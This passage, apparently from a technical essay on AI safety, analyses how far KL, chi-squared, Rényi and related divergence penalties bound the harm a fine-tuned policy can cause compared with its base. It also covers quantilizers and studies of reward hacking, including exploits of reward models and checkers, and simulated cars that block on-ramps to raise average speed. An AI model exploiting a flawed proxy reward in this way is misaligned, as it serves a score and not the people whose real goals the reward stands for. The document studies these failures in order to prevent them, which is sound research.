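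By the same arithmetic, a policy's KL divergence must be below about 0.000006 nats to guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-billion event stays below one in a million, which is already a thousandfold increase. *Closing the Loop* took a value of 0.003, about 500 times larger, as a sign that training had barely changed the model.

Cohen and colleagues point out that some alternatives to KL divergence are worse. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of actions. A limit of 0.001 on that distance lets a policy take a disastrous action once in a thousand decisions even if the base never takes it. KL divergence would be infinite in that case, so limiting it at least rules out actions that are impossible under the base.

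### What a small figure per token adds up to

All of this applies to whole responses. Over a response, the tokens' density ratios multiply and the per-token KL divergences add up, so an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

A policy could use those 10 nats in very different ways:

- It could always do something that the base does once in about 22,000 tries, since p = 1 gives KL = log(1/b) and e¹⁰ is about 22,000.
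- It could do something that the base does once in a billion tries about half the time.
- It could do something with a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, once in 100 tries. The first term of the formula is then 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, less a small correction.

Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model scores highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. A policy that copied Llama 2 99 per cent of the time and produced this sequence the other 1 per cent would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2. For sequences of 133 tokens, the length in their search, that is about 0.1 nats per token, yet the density ratio of the sequence is around 10⁵⁸⁰. The example does not suggest that training would produce such a policy, because the sequence added so little to the average reward that a policy could gain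 much more with the same KL divergence.

A huge ratio on a single response is not alarming in itself. Almost any particular long text has a tiny probability. If a model's uncertainty is about 1 nat per token, an ordinary 1,000-token response also has a base probability of around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A policy that puts most of its probability on one of many equivalent harmless wordings will have a huge density ratio on that wording. Expected cost depends on the combined probability of all the responses that do a given kind of harm, which may be far larger than the probability of any one of them. The ceiling applies to these classes as well as to single responses, and the first two items in the list are worrying mainly because whole classes of harmful behaviour could have base probabilities that small.

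A per-token average of the KL divergence also doesn't show where the model changed. A model might match its base on 999 tokens out of 1,000 and, at one decisive point, always produce a token that the base produces once in 22,000 times. Its average would be 0.01 nats per token. A model that differed slightly from its base at every token could have the same average.

### Many small steps, and quantilizing a sequence

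Small changes at every step can be just as dangerous, even if the ratio is capped at each one. MIRI mentions that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games, largely because the ratios multiply. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, each step has a cap of 1/q, but the cap for the whole sequence is (1/q)^T. Choosing from the top hundredth at each of 100 steps gives a cap of 10²⁰⁰, which is too large to provide a useful guarantee.

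Even mild selection can have a large effect over many choices. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices between two options, A and B, that are equally likely under the base, and A always scores slightly higher. A quantilizer with q of about 0.88 chooses A 57 per cent of the time. The largest ratio at any step is 1.14 and the KL divergence per step is just under 0.01 nats, so the probabilities at each step are close to the base's. Suppose also that harm occurs if the agent chooses A at least 550 times. The probability of this is less than one in a thousand under the base and about 90 per cent under the quantilizer. The sequence consisting entirely of A is 1.14¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁷, times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base.

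A quantilizer still has the advantage that its cap can be calculated in advance. If it discards the worst 1 per cent at each of 1,000 steps, no class of sequences becomes more than about 23,000 times as likely, and its total KL divergence is at most 10.05 nats. A trained policy with the same total KL divergence may have made some class of sequences a billion times as likely.

Quantilizing over complete sequences avoids the multiplication and restores the cap of 1/q, but it requires comparing whole plans or responses at once. A cap of 1/q at each step also limits the total harm to 1/q times the base's if the total is the sum of separate harms from each decision and earlier decisions do not affect later situations. The example with 1,000 choices breaks this assumption because no single choice of A does any harm.

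Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for sequential decisions that lies between these two. An agent moves among a finite set of states, each with a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. Later rewards and penalties count for less. The designers know only one other thing about the penalties, which is that a trusted reference policy incurs at most 1 unit in expectation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value of reward minus η times penalty, where η is the weight on the penalty. Kosoy calls this policy *quantilal*.

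The worst case follows from the same argument as for a single decision. An adversary does the most harm by putting the whole penalty in the state whose share of the agent's time, with later times counting for less, has grown by the largest factor compared with the reference policy. The greatest possible expected penalty equals that factor. A quantilal policy can therefore change its behaviour considerably at individual steps without a large penalty, as long as no state becomes much more common. It also accounts for how early decisions lead to later states, which quantilizing each step separately does not.

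The calculation is feasible when the states can be listed. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that an algorithm can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result assumes that the weight on the future shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

How much this helps depends on what the states include. In the example with 1,000 choices, a penalty for choosing A 550 times is a penalty on a state only if the state includes a running count. If it does, the rise in probability from one in a thousand to 90 per cent is a large ratio, and the quantilal policy would be penalised for it. For a language model, the natural state is all the text so far. The model can reach each such state by only one route, so the ratio for a state is the density ratio of that text, and the number of states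 grows exponentially with length. Kosoy's method then gives no better guarantee than a cap on the ratio for whole responses, and computing it by listing the states would take far too long. The method would be most useful where a short summary of the situation, such as a robot's position or a trader's current holdings, is enough to determine the harm.

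## What a small KL divergence does guarantee

A policy with a small KL divergence from its base cannot change the probability of any event by much in absolute terms, though it can multiply the probability of a very rare event. *Pinsker's inequality* limits the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, to √(KL/2). At 0.01 nats the limit is about 0.07, so if the base gives rude answers 2 per cent of the time, the policy gives them at most about 9 per cent of the time.

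### Costs with a known maximum

Suppose no action costs more than B. Only actions that have become more likely can raise the expected cost. Together they gain no more probability than the total variation distance, and each unit of probability adds at most B. So

E_π[C] − E_γ[C] ≤ B · √(KL/2).

In the stock-market example, the lightly trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.021 nats and the worst plan costs 100. The inequality limits the increase in expected cost to about 10, so the policy's expected cost is at most about 11. It actually stays at 1. At 2 nats the square root reaches 1, and from there on the bound is no use, because no policy can raise the expected cost by more than B.

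This guarantee, like the quantilizer's, covers every cost function in its range. But the increase it allows is proportional to the worst possible cost, no matter how rarely the base incurs that cost. The bound is therefore most useful for everyday harms, where the worst case is not much worse than the typical one.

### Light-tailed costs

The *Donsker–Varadhan inequality* replaces the maximum cost with a condition on how often the base incurs high costs. To derive it, take any function f of the action and tilt the base by it, giving γ_f(a) = γ(a) · e^f(a) / E_γ[e^f]. Writing out the policy's KL divergence from this tilted distribution gives

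KL(π‖γ_f) = KL(π‖γ) − E_π[f] + log E_γ[e^f].

The left side is never negative, so E_π[f] is at most KL(π‖γ) + log E_γ[e^f]. Now let f be λ · (C − E_γ[C]) for some positive number λ, and divide by λ:

E_π[C] − E_γ[C] ≤ ( KL + log E_γ[exp(λ(C − E_γ[C]))] ) / λ.

This holds for every positive λ, so we can choose whichever gives the lowest bound.

A cost is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if the logarithm on the right is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Roughly, this means that extreme costs are no more common under the base than they would be in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The bound is then KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is lowest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, and so

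E_π[C] − E_γ[C] ≤ σ · √(2·KL).

Any cost between 0 and B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, and putting that value into the formula gives back B · √(KL/2).

Mroueh applies the same inequality to rewards. Experimenters had repeatedly found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Mroueh shows that, if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the base, no training algorithm can exceed this square-root rate. For tails closer to an exponential distribution, which Mroueh calls sub-gamma, the limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself.

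For light-tailed costs, this can be a much stronger guarantee than a ratio cap. Suppose the base's expected cost and σ are both 1, and the policy has a KL divergence of 10 nats. The expected cost can then rise by at most 4.5, to 5.5. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has a ratio cap of about 22,000, and the cap alone guarantees only that its expected cost is at most about 22,000. Someone who knows that costs are light-tailed under the base therefore has good reason to watch the KL divergence, but the quantilizer's guarantee is meant for people who don't know that.

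### The bounds applied to a rare disaster

In the earlier example, the probability of a disaster rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand at a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats. If the disaster has a cost of a billion units and nothing else has a cost, the expected cost rises from 1 unit to a million.

| Bound | Permitted increase in expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pinsker | 80 million |
| Sub-Gaussian, with the smallest valid σ | 25 million |
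| Donsker–Varadhan, with the best λ | 1 million |
| Actual increase | 1 million |

All three bounds are correct, but none would reassure someone whose base distribution has an expected cost of 1. No inequality based on this KL divergence and this distribution of costs can give a tighter bound than the best Donsker–Varadhan bound, which already equals the actual increase (to within rounding).

In the sub-Gaussian formula, σ must be at least about 155 million here, although the standard deviation of the cost under the base is only about 31,600. The gap arises because a single rare and enormous cost makes the tail far heavier than that of a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. Using the standard deviation as σ gives a limit of about 5,000, which is 200 times too low. Estimating σ from data would be even worse, because every cost in a sample that missed the disaster would be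 zero.

Pinsker's inequality limits the increase to 10 units only if the KL divergence is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ nats. Developers could not verify a divergence that small by sampling, and any useful amount of training would push the policy above it.

### An approximate ratio cap

A small KL divergence limits how often the policy takes actions with a large density ratio, though it does not cap the ratio itself. Let L be log(π(a)/γ(a)) for an action a drawn from the policy π, where γ is the base distribution. The average of L is the KL divergence. If L were never negative, Markov's inequality would limit the probability that L exceeds any positive s to at most KL/s. But L is negative for actions that the policy makes less likely than the base does, and these negative values can offset large positive ones in the average.

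The offset is small. Since log x is never more than x − 1, the negative values contribute at most

Σ π(a) · log(γ(a)/π(a)) ≤ Σ (γ(a) − π(a)),

where both sums run over the actions that the policy makes less likely. The right-hand sum is the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL/2). The positive values therefore average at most KL + √(KL/2), and Markov's inequality gives

P_π(L > s) ≤ (KL + √(KL/2)) / s.

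This is an approximate cap on the density ratio, which is at most e^s except on a set of actions to which the policy assigns a small, stated probability.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove a version that is usually tighter. The probability of a ratio above N is at most

KL / (log N − 1 + 1/N).

| KL (nats) | Ratio above | Simple bound on its probability | Bound from Chen and colleagues |
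|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.0058 | 0.00078 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.078 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Both bounds shrink only with the logarithm of the ratio. At 1 nat, the policy could put more than a quarter of its probability on actions that it makes over 100 times as likely, and nearly 8 per cent on actions it makes over a million times as likely. The bounds can be improved only a little, because Chen and colleagues show that a pair of two-outcome distributions comes close to their bound, and the disaster example also comes close. With a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats and a ratio of a million, their formula gives 0.001, which is the probability of the disaster under the policy.

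Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that the KL divergence can make large ratios look rarer or more common than they are. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to find paths through graphs, and compared each model with the distribution that produced its training data. Here the data distribution corresponds to the policy and the model to the base. In one task, the KL divergence fell steadily during training, while the share of the data with a large ratio sometimes rose. In another, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, but the share with a large ratio did not, because much of the divergence came from a small portion of problems that the model could not learn.

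### From the approximate cap to a cost bound

The approximate cap leads to a bound that looks like the quantilizer's with an extra term. Choose any threshold M. Actions with a ratio of at most M contribute no more than M times the base's expected cost. The rest contribute at most B each time the policy takes one, so

E_π[C] ≤ M · E_γ[C] + B · P_π(ratio > M).

When the maximum cost B is modest, this can give a lower limit than Pinsker's inequality. If the base's expected cost is 1, B is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.0128 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the expected cost to 9.0. Setting M to 3 and using the tighter formula for the probability lowers the limit to 6.0.

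If B is a billion, the best choice of M is about 100,000, which gives a limit of 1.3 million, nearly all of it from the extra term. A lower M makes the first term smaller but the extra term larger. With M at 10,000, the KL divergence would have to be about 8 billionths of a nat to reduce the extra term to a single unit. The extra term is proportional to the worst possible cost, as in Pinsker's inequality, so the designers would need to know that cost and have some reason to think it moderate.

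### Discarding the actions with large ratios

Information theorists have studied approximate caps for other reasons. Jain, Radhakrishnan and Sen (2007), in *A theorem about relative entropy of quantum states*, prove the substate theorem and use it to study how much private information two parties must reveal to answer a question together. Under its classical version, converted from bits to nats, the policy gives a total probability of less than 1/r to actions with a ratio above e^(r(KL + log 2)), for any r above 1.

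The theorem's main addition is a way to build a policy with a true cap, by discarding the actions whose ratios exceed e^(r(KL + log 2)) and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The resulting policy has a ratio cap of r/(r − 1) · e^(r(KL + log 2)), and its total variation distance from the original is at most 1/r. A policy with a small KL divergence is therefore always close to one that satisfies the quantilizer's condition, though the cap may be very high. At 1 nat, with r = 10, the theorem gives a cap of 25 million. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives about 67,000 for the same distance.

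Jain and Nayak (2011), in *Short proofs of the Quantum Substate Theorem*, treat the lowest max-divergence of any distribution within a given distance of the original as a separate quantity. *Tight relations and equivalences between smooth relative entropies* (2025) tightens the quantum version of the theorem, but its bound on max-divergence still grows in proportion to the KL divergence and rises steeply as the permitted distance shrinks.

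A policy can be this close to a safe one without being nearly safe itself. In the disaster example, discarding the one action with a large ratio leaves the base distribution without the disaster. This distribution has a ratio cap of 1.000000001 and an expected cost of zero, and its distance from the policy is only 0.001. All of the policy's expected cost comes from the 0.001 probability it gives to the disaster.

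### How large a typical ratio is

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another, weighting each sample by its density ratio. A developer could use it to estimate a policy's expected cost from the base model's responses. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate takes about e^KL responses if the log of the density ratio is usually close to its mean. In this sense, e^KL is the size of a typical ratio.

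The log-ratio is often close to its mean when a long sequence contains many small, independent changes. The earlier agent that makes 1,000 choices between A and B, and chooses A 57 per cent of the time instead of half, has a total KL divergence of about 9.8 nats. Its log-ratio has a standard deviation of about 4.4. The ratio exceeds 10 billion in only about one in 1,000 sequences, though the largest possible ratio is around 10⁵⁷. The KL divergence alone guarantees only that the probability of exceeding 10 billion is at most about 45 per cent. The approximate cap for a policy like this one is therefore far better than the general formula gives, but showing this requires knowing how the policy makes its choices.

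The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis makes this dependence explicit. With e^(KL + t) samples, their upper bound on the average error includes a term for the probability, under the policy, that the log-ratio exceeds the KL divergence by more than t/2. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the theorem is more precise than the e^KL threshold in Chatterjee and Diaconis's abstract. The bound also grows with the root mean square, under the policy, of the quantity we are estimating, and a rare, enormous cost makes this very large.

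For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis give a different sample size. They restrict the policy to the cases where an event A happens, which is called conditioning on A, and use that restricted policy's KL divergence from the base to find how many samples are needed to estimate A's probability to within a small percentage. In the disaster example, the overall KL divergence is small because nothing goes wrong in 999 decisions out of 1,000, and e^KL is 1.013, which suggests that a sample or two would be enough. Conditioned on the disaster, however, the policy's KL divergence from the base is the natural logarithm of a billion, or 20.7 nats, so the estimate needs about a billion samples.

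### When the form of the policy gives a cap

The best reply on behalf of KL penalties is that training does not produce an arbitrary policy with a small KL divergence. The optimum under the penalty is the exponentially tilted policy, whose density ratio is exp(U(a)/β) divided by the base's average of exp(U/β). That average is at least exp(E_γ[U]/β), by Jensen's inequality, so

π(a)/γ(a) ≤ exp( (max U − E_γ[U]) / β ).

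If the proxy reward has a maximum and we know β, this is a true ratio cap. It gives the quantilizer's guarantee for every non-negative cost, without assuming anything about how large the cost can get.

In the disaster example, the disaster scores 13.8β more than everything else. The formula then correctly gives a cap of about a million, which is alarming, even though the KL divergence is only 0.0128 nats. Now suppose the reward is 1 for half of the base's responses and 0 for the other half, and β is 3.1. The tilted policy's KL divergence is again about 0.0128 nats, but its largest ratio is only 1.16. We can distinguish the two cases from the form of the policy, together with β and the range of the reward, but not from the KL divergence.

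The cap quickly becomes useless as β shrinks. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the base averages 0.5, the cap is 148 at β = 0.1, about 270,000 at 0.04 and 5 × 10²¹ at 0.01. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) find the same exponential dependence on 1/β in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Resetting the reference policy raises the cap further. If training reaches the optimum k times with the same reward and resets the reference to the new policy each time, the final policy is the original base tilted by exp(kU/β), so the exponent in the cap is k times as large.

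Pass-or-fail rewards are an exception. If the base passes with probability s, the tilted policy makes no response more than 1/s times as likely as the base does, however small β is. This is the cap of a quantilizer with q = s. The cap is only 2 on a problem that the base passes half the time, but it is a million on a problem that the base passes once in a million tries, and some of those rare passes may be exploits of the checker.

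### Rewards with no maximum

Mroueh notes that most reward models have no maximum score, because their final layer can output any number. The density ratio then has no cap, even when high scores are very rare. Suppose the proxy reward has a standard normal distribution under the base, and β is 1. The tilted policy shifts this distribution up by 1, and its KL divergence from the base is only 0.5 nats. The density ratio at a score of x is exp(x − 1/2), which is about 90 at x = 5 and over 13,000 at x = 10, and it keeps growing without limit as x increases.

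The policy rarely reaches such scores. If harm occurs only above a score of 10, the shift makes it about 15,000 times as likely, but still only about once in 10¹⁹ decisions. A quantity that grows in line with the score rises by 1 on average, which is exactly the bound σ · √(2·KL). The shift is dangerous only if harm rises extremely fast with the score, a case that the quantilizer's guarantee covers but the tilted policy's does not. A developer can restore the cap by clipping the reward at some maximum, though with a typical β and a wide reward range the cap will be enormous.

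### Policies that fall short of the optimum

The cap also belongs to the optimum, which training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target distribution and failing to approximate a good one, and note that the target may lie outside the set of distributions that a language model can represent. Writing π* for the tilted policy, we can rewrite the training objective as

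E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖γ) = β · log E_γ[exp(U/β)] − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, so a policy whose objective is δ below the maximum has a KL divergence of exactly δ/β from the tilted policy.

So near-optimal training gives a small KL divergence from a policy that has a ratio cap, but it does not give the trained policy a cap. Suppose the tilted policy causes a disaster once in a billion decisions and the trained policy causes one once in a thousand, with the probabilities of all other outcomes kept in the same proportions. The KL divergence between them is 0.0128 nats. At β = 0.04, this puts the trained policy's objective about 0.0005 below the optimum, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, and a developer who saw that gap would conclude that training had converged.

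## Which divergence bounds which kinds of cost

If designers know only the expected cost under the base distribution, a cap on the density ratio is enough to bound the new policy's expected cost. A limit on KL divergence is enough only if they also know that costs have a maximum or a light tail. Several other divergences are between these two in strength, and which one is enough depends on what the designers can assume about rare, severe harms.

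### Matching severity to probability

Suppose one event has probability b under the base distribution and costs c, and everything else costs nothing. An assumption about costs under the base distribution then limits c. If the expected cost is at most 1, c is at most 1/b, which is a billion for a one-in-a-billion event. If the expected square of the cost is at most 1, c is at most 1/√b, or about 31,600 for the same event. If the expected value of e^C is at most 2, where C is the cost, c is at most about log(1/b), or 20.7 for that event.

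If an event has cost c, probability b under the base distribution, and probability p under the policy, its expected cost under the policy is p · c. A limit on divergence caps p, and this bounds the expected cost if the cap falls at least as fast as the permitted cost rises as b shrinks. Under max-divergence, the cap is proportional to b, so the expected cost stays bounded even if c grows as 1/b. Under KL, the cap falls only as 1/log(1/b), so the expected cost stays bounded only if c grows no faster than log(1/b).

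The table sets each divergence to 1 nat and takes b as one in a billion.

| Known about the base's costs | Highest possible cost of the event | Divergence that suffices | Ceiling on p | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of C is at most 1 | 1,000,000,000 | Max-divergence | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 |
| Mean of C² is at most 1 | 31,600 | Rényi, order 2 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 |
| Mean of C³ is at most 1 | 1,000 | Rényi, order 1.5 | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
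| Mean of e^C is at most 2 | 20.7 | KL | 0.059 | 1.2 |

The values in the last column are small because each row pairs an assumption with a divergence that matches it. If the designers limited KL but knew only the mean of C, the highest expected cost from this one event would be 59 million, and it would be higher for rarer events.

### The bound for a finite moment

The two middle rows come from Hölder's inequality. The Rényi divergence of order α is

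D_α(π‖γ) = log E_γ[(π/γ)^α] / (α − 1).

Let k = α/(α − 1), so that order 2 goes with k = 2 and order 1.5 with k = 3. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product by a power mean of order α for one factor and a power mean of order k for the other. Applied to the density ratio and the cost, it gives

E_π[C] = E_γ[(π/γ) · C] ≤ (E_γ[(π/γ)^α])^(1/α) · (E_γ[C^k])^(1/k) = (e^(D_α) · E_γ[C^k])^(1/k).

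Setting C to 1 on an event and 0 elsewhere gives the ceiling on the event's probability:

p ≤ (b · e^(D_α))^((α − 1)/α).

For the Rényi divergence of order 2, the exponent is one half, so if an event becomes a million times less likely under the base distribution, the upper bound on its probability under the policy falls by a factor of a thousand.

As α goes to infinity, k goes to 1 and the bound becomes the quantilizer's guarantee. As α falls to 1, k goes to infinity and the right-hand side approaches the highest possible cost, so the bound becomes uninformative. A bound using KL therefore requires the separate Donsker–Varadhan argument and the stronger assumption that the cost has finite exponential moments. A cost with a power-law tail doesn't satisfy this assumption, though it may have a finite mean and variance.

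An adversary can reach the Hölder bound by making each action's cost proportional to (π/γ)^(α − 1). Designers who know only the k-th moment of cost therefore need a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, just as those who know only the mean need a cap on π/γ. A limit at a higher order also works, because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

### Known variance and the chi-squared divergence

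The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the density ratio under the base. With the variance of cost, it gives a bound on the increase in expected cost. Subtracting the mean from each factor and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[C] − E_γ[C] = E_γ[(π/γ − 1) · (C − E_γ[C])] ≤ √(χ² · Var_γ(C)).

The expected cost can therefore rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. When the probability of a disaster costing a billion units rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, χ² is 1,000 and the standard deviation of cost is about 31,600. Multiplying √χ² by the standard deviation gives a limit of one million, which is the actual increase. For the lightly trained policy in the stock-market example, χ² is 0.041 and the standard deviation is just under 10, so the expected cost can rise by at most 2, compared with the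 limit of about 10 from Pinsker's inequality.

The Cauchy–Schwarz argument does not require costs to be non-negative, so it also applies to the error X = U − V when the proxy can either overstate or understate utility. Knowing the variance of the error therefore gives a guarantee in the setting with unlimited hidden harms and benefits, where Carey found none. In the earlier example with ten actions and a hidden harm and a hidden benefit of 10,000 each, the standard deviation of the error is about 4,470 and χ² is 4, so the expected error can rise by at most about 8,940. It rises by 5,000. Making the harm and the benefit a thousand times larger would also make the standard deviation a thousand times larger, so knowing the variance rules that out.

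### Total variation and reversed KL

Some common measures of closeness hardly depend on how rare a disaster was under the base. In the table, the policy's probability of disaster is fixed at one in a thousand, and the base's probability varies.

| | b = 10⁻⁶ | b = 10⁻⁹ | b = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of the disaster | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Total variation distance | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
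| Reversed KL, KL(γ‖π) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| KL(π‖γ) | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Max-divergence | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

If costs range from zero to a known maximum B, a policy's expected cost can exceed the base distribution's by at most B times the total variation distance between them. Pinsker's bound is derived from this limit. The limit is exact because an adversary can assign cost B to every action that the policy makes more likely and zero to the rest. If costs have no maximum, total variation distance gives no guarantee.

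Total variation is a poor constraint because moving a given amount of probability adds the same distance whichever action receives it. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximizes expected reward within a limit on total variation, it makes an action more likely than the base does only if that action is optimal for that reward. If the agent had raised the probability of any other action, it could move some of that increase to an optimal action and raise the expected reward without increasing the distance, so its policy would not have been the best one available. The theorem holds even if the base is a perfect copy of a trusted policy.

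In the stock-market example, an agent with a total variation limit of 0.1 would move 0.1 of probability from the index fund, the lowest-scoring plan, to flooding the market, and would then cause a crash 11 per cent of the time. Even if the base caused a crash only once in a billion decisions, this agent would cause one 10 per cent of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one at most once in 100 million decisions.

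Reversed KL, which averages under the base, gives no weight to actions that the base never takes. A policy that copies the base 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise takes such an action has a reversed KL of only 0.001 nats. With a reversed KL of 1 nat, it could take that action 63 per cent of the time. The ordinary KL divergence would be infinite in both cases, though language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero.

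### The hockey-stick divergence

Designers sometimes know both the base's expected cost and a maximum cost. The measure that fits this combination is the *hockey-stick divergence*, which takes its name from the shape of the function max(x − M, 0):

H_M(π‖γ) = Σ max(π(a) − M · γ(a), 0).

The hockey-stick divergence at M is the probability we would have to remove from the policy so that no action has more than M times its base probability. It is zero exactly when the policy has a ratio cap of M, and at M = 1 it is the total variation distance.

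The policy's probabilities are at most M times the base's plus this excess, and the excess can cost at most B per unit of probability. So

E_π[C] ≤ M · E_γ[C] + B · H_M(π‖γ).

If every action with a ratio above M has cost B and every other action has zero cost, the two sides of the bound are equal. The hockey-stick divergence is therefore the exact measure of an approximate ratio cap for costs between 0 and B. The earlier bound for an approximate cap counted the whole probability of the actions that break the cap, although only the part above the cap matters. With M at 500,000, the policy that causes a disaster once in a thousand decisions gives those actions a probability of 0.001, but only 0.0005 of that probability is above the cap. The new bound gives the true expected cost, one million, for every M from 1 to a million, while the earlier bound gives at least 1.3 million.

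Hockey-stick divergences also explain why a large ratio raises chi-squared much more than KL. Apart from a term for the actions that the policy makes less likely, KL is the integral of H_M/M over all M above 1, and chi-squared is the integral of 2 · H_M. Dividing by M gives the excess above very high caps little weight in KL. In the disaster example, the excess reaches zero only when M is a million. Values of M below 1,000 make up a thousandth of that range, but they contribute more than half of the KL divergence and only about 0.2 per cent of the chi-squared divergence.

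### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the chi-squared inequality into a guarantee about true reward. They assume that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions visited by a base policy. *Reward hacking* then means that a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes proxies that were unrelated to the goal from the start, but allows a proxy to be wrong by any amount in states and actions that the base policy rarely visits.

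Their theorem, with σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations of proxy reward and true utility under the base, is

(E_π[V] − E_γ[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( (E_π[U] − E_γ[U])/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

To prove this, we rescale U and V so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base. The difference U − rV then has variance 1 − r², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) under the policy. Any further rise in the proxy U must come from V.

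Suppose r = 0.9, χ² = 1, and training raises the proxy by 0.8 standard deviations. The true reward must rise by at least 0.4 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the formula gives −0.13, so the policy may have become worse than the base. A positive value proves an improvement, and the formula gives zero for the base policy, so a policy that maximizes the formula never does worse than the base. But maximizing it may miss an available improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy improves on the base in both proxy and true reward, but the formula is not positive for any policy.

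The theorem is hard to use against rare disasters because the designers have to know r. Suppose the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and omits only a disaster that costs a billion units and happens once in a billion decisions. If the disaster is independent of the proxy, the true correlation is about 0.00003. A sample of a million decisions would almost certainly contain no disaster, so the measured correlation would be exactly 1 and the penalty given by the theorem would be zero.

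The distributions in the theorem are *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later times counting for less. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on the action probabilities in each state generally cannot give such a guarantee, because a small change in one state can make a bad state much more likely later. In their example, a controller for a simulated diabetes patient gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. The action probabilities remain similar, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

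### KL and chi-squared in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where optimizing the proxy alone leads to reward hacking:

- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Unpenalized training produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps so that the highway stayed clear.
- In pandemic control, the proxy ignores the political cost of some decisions about lockdowns.
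- In glucose control, the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger, more robust one stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy columns show the better of two versions, one measured over states and the other over states and actions.

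| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | (same as on actions) | (same as on actions) |
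| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Moving the penalty from actions to occupancy made a large difference in the pandemic and glucose environments, where penalties on actions brought almost no improvement over the base. Replacing KL with chi-squared mattered less. It clearly helped in the grid world and helped less in traffic and glucose. KL had the better median in the pandemic environment, though it varied more between runs. In RLHF the medians differed by 0.13, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared.

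The experimenters chose the best weight by looking at the true reward, which developers could not do. This favours chi-squared somewhat, since it tended to work over a wider range of weights. Occupancy is also harder to control than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of occupancies with a second network, trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The experiments measure average true reward, which would barely change because of a one-in-a-billion disaster of ordinary size, so they test chi-squared more as a practical penalty than as protection against the rarest harms.

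For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, occupancy and action penalties are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to start to differ as developers train agents on long conversations and tool use.

### Chi-squared penalties in preference training

A chi-squared penalty also leads to a much lower ratio cap at the optimum than a KL penalty of the same weight. Suppose training maximizes E_π[U] − (β/2) · χ². The best policy's density ratio is then

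π(a)/γ(a) = max( (U(a) − λ)/β, 0 ),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio grows in a straight line with the reward, where the exponentially tilted policy's ratio grows exponentially. Because λ is at least E_γ[U] − β, the ratio is at most

1 + (max U − E_γ[U])/β.

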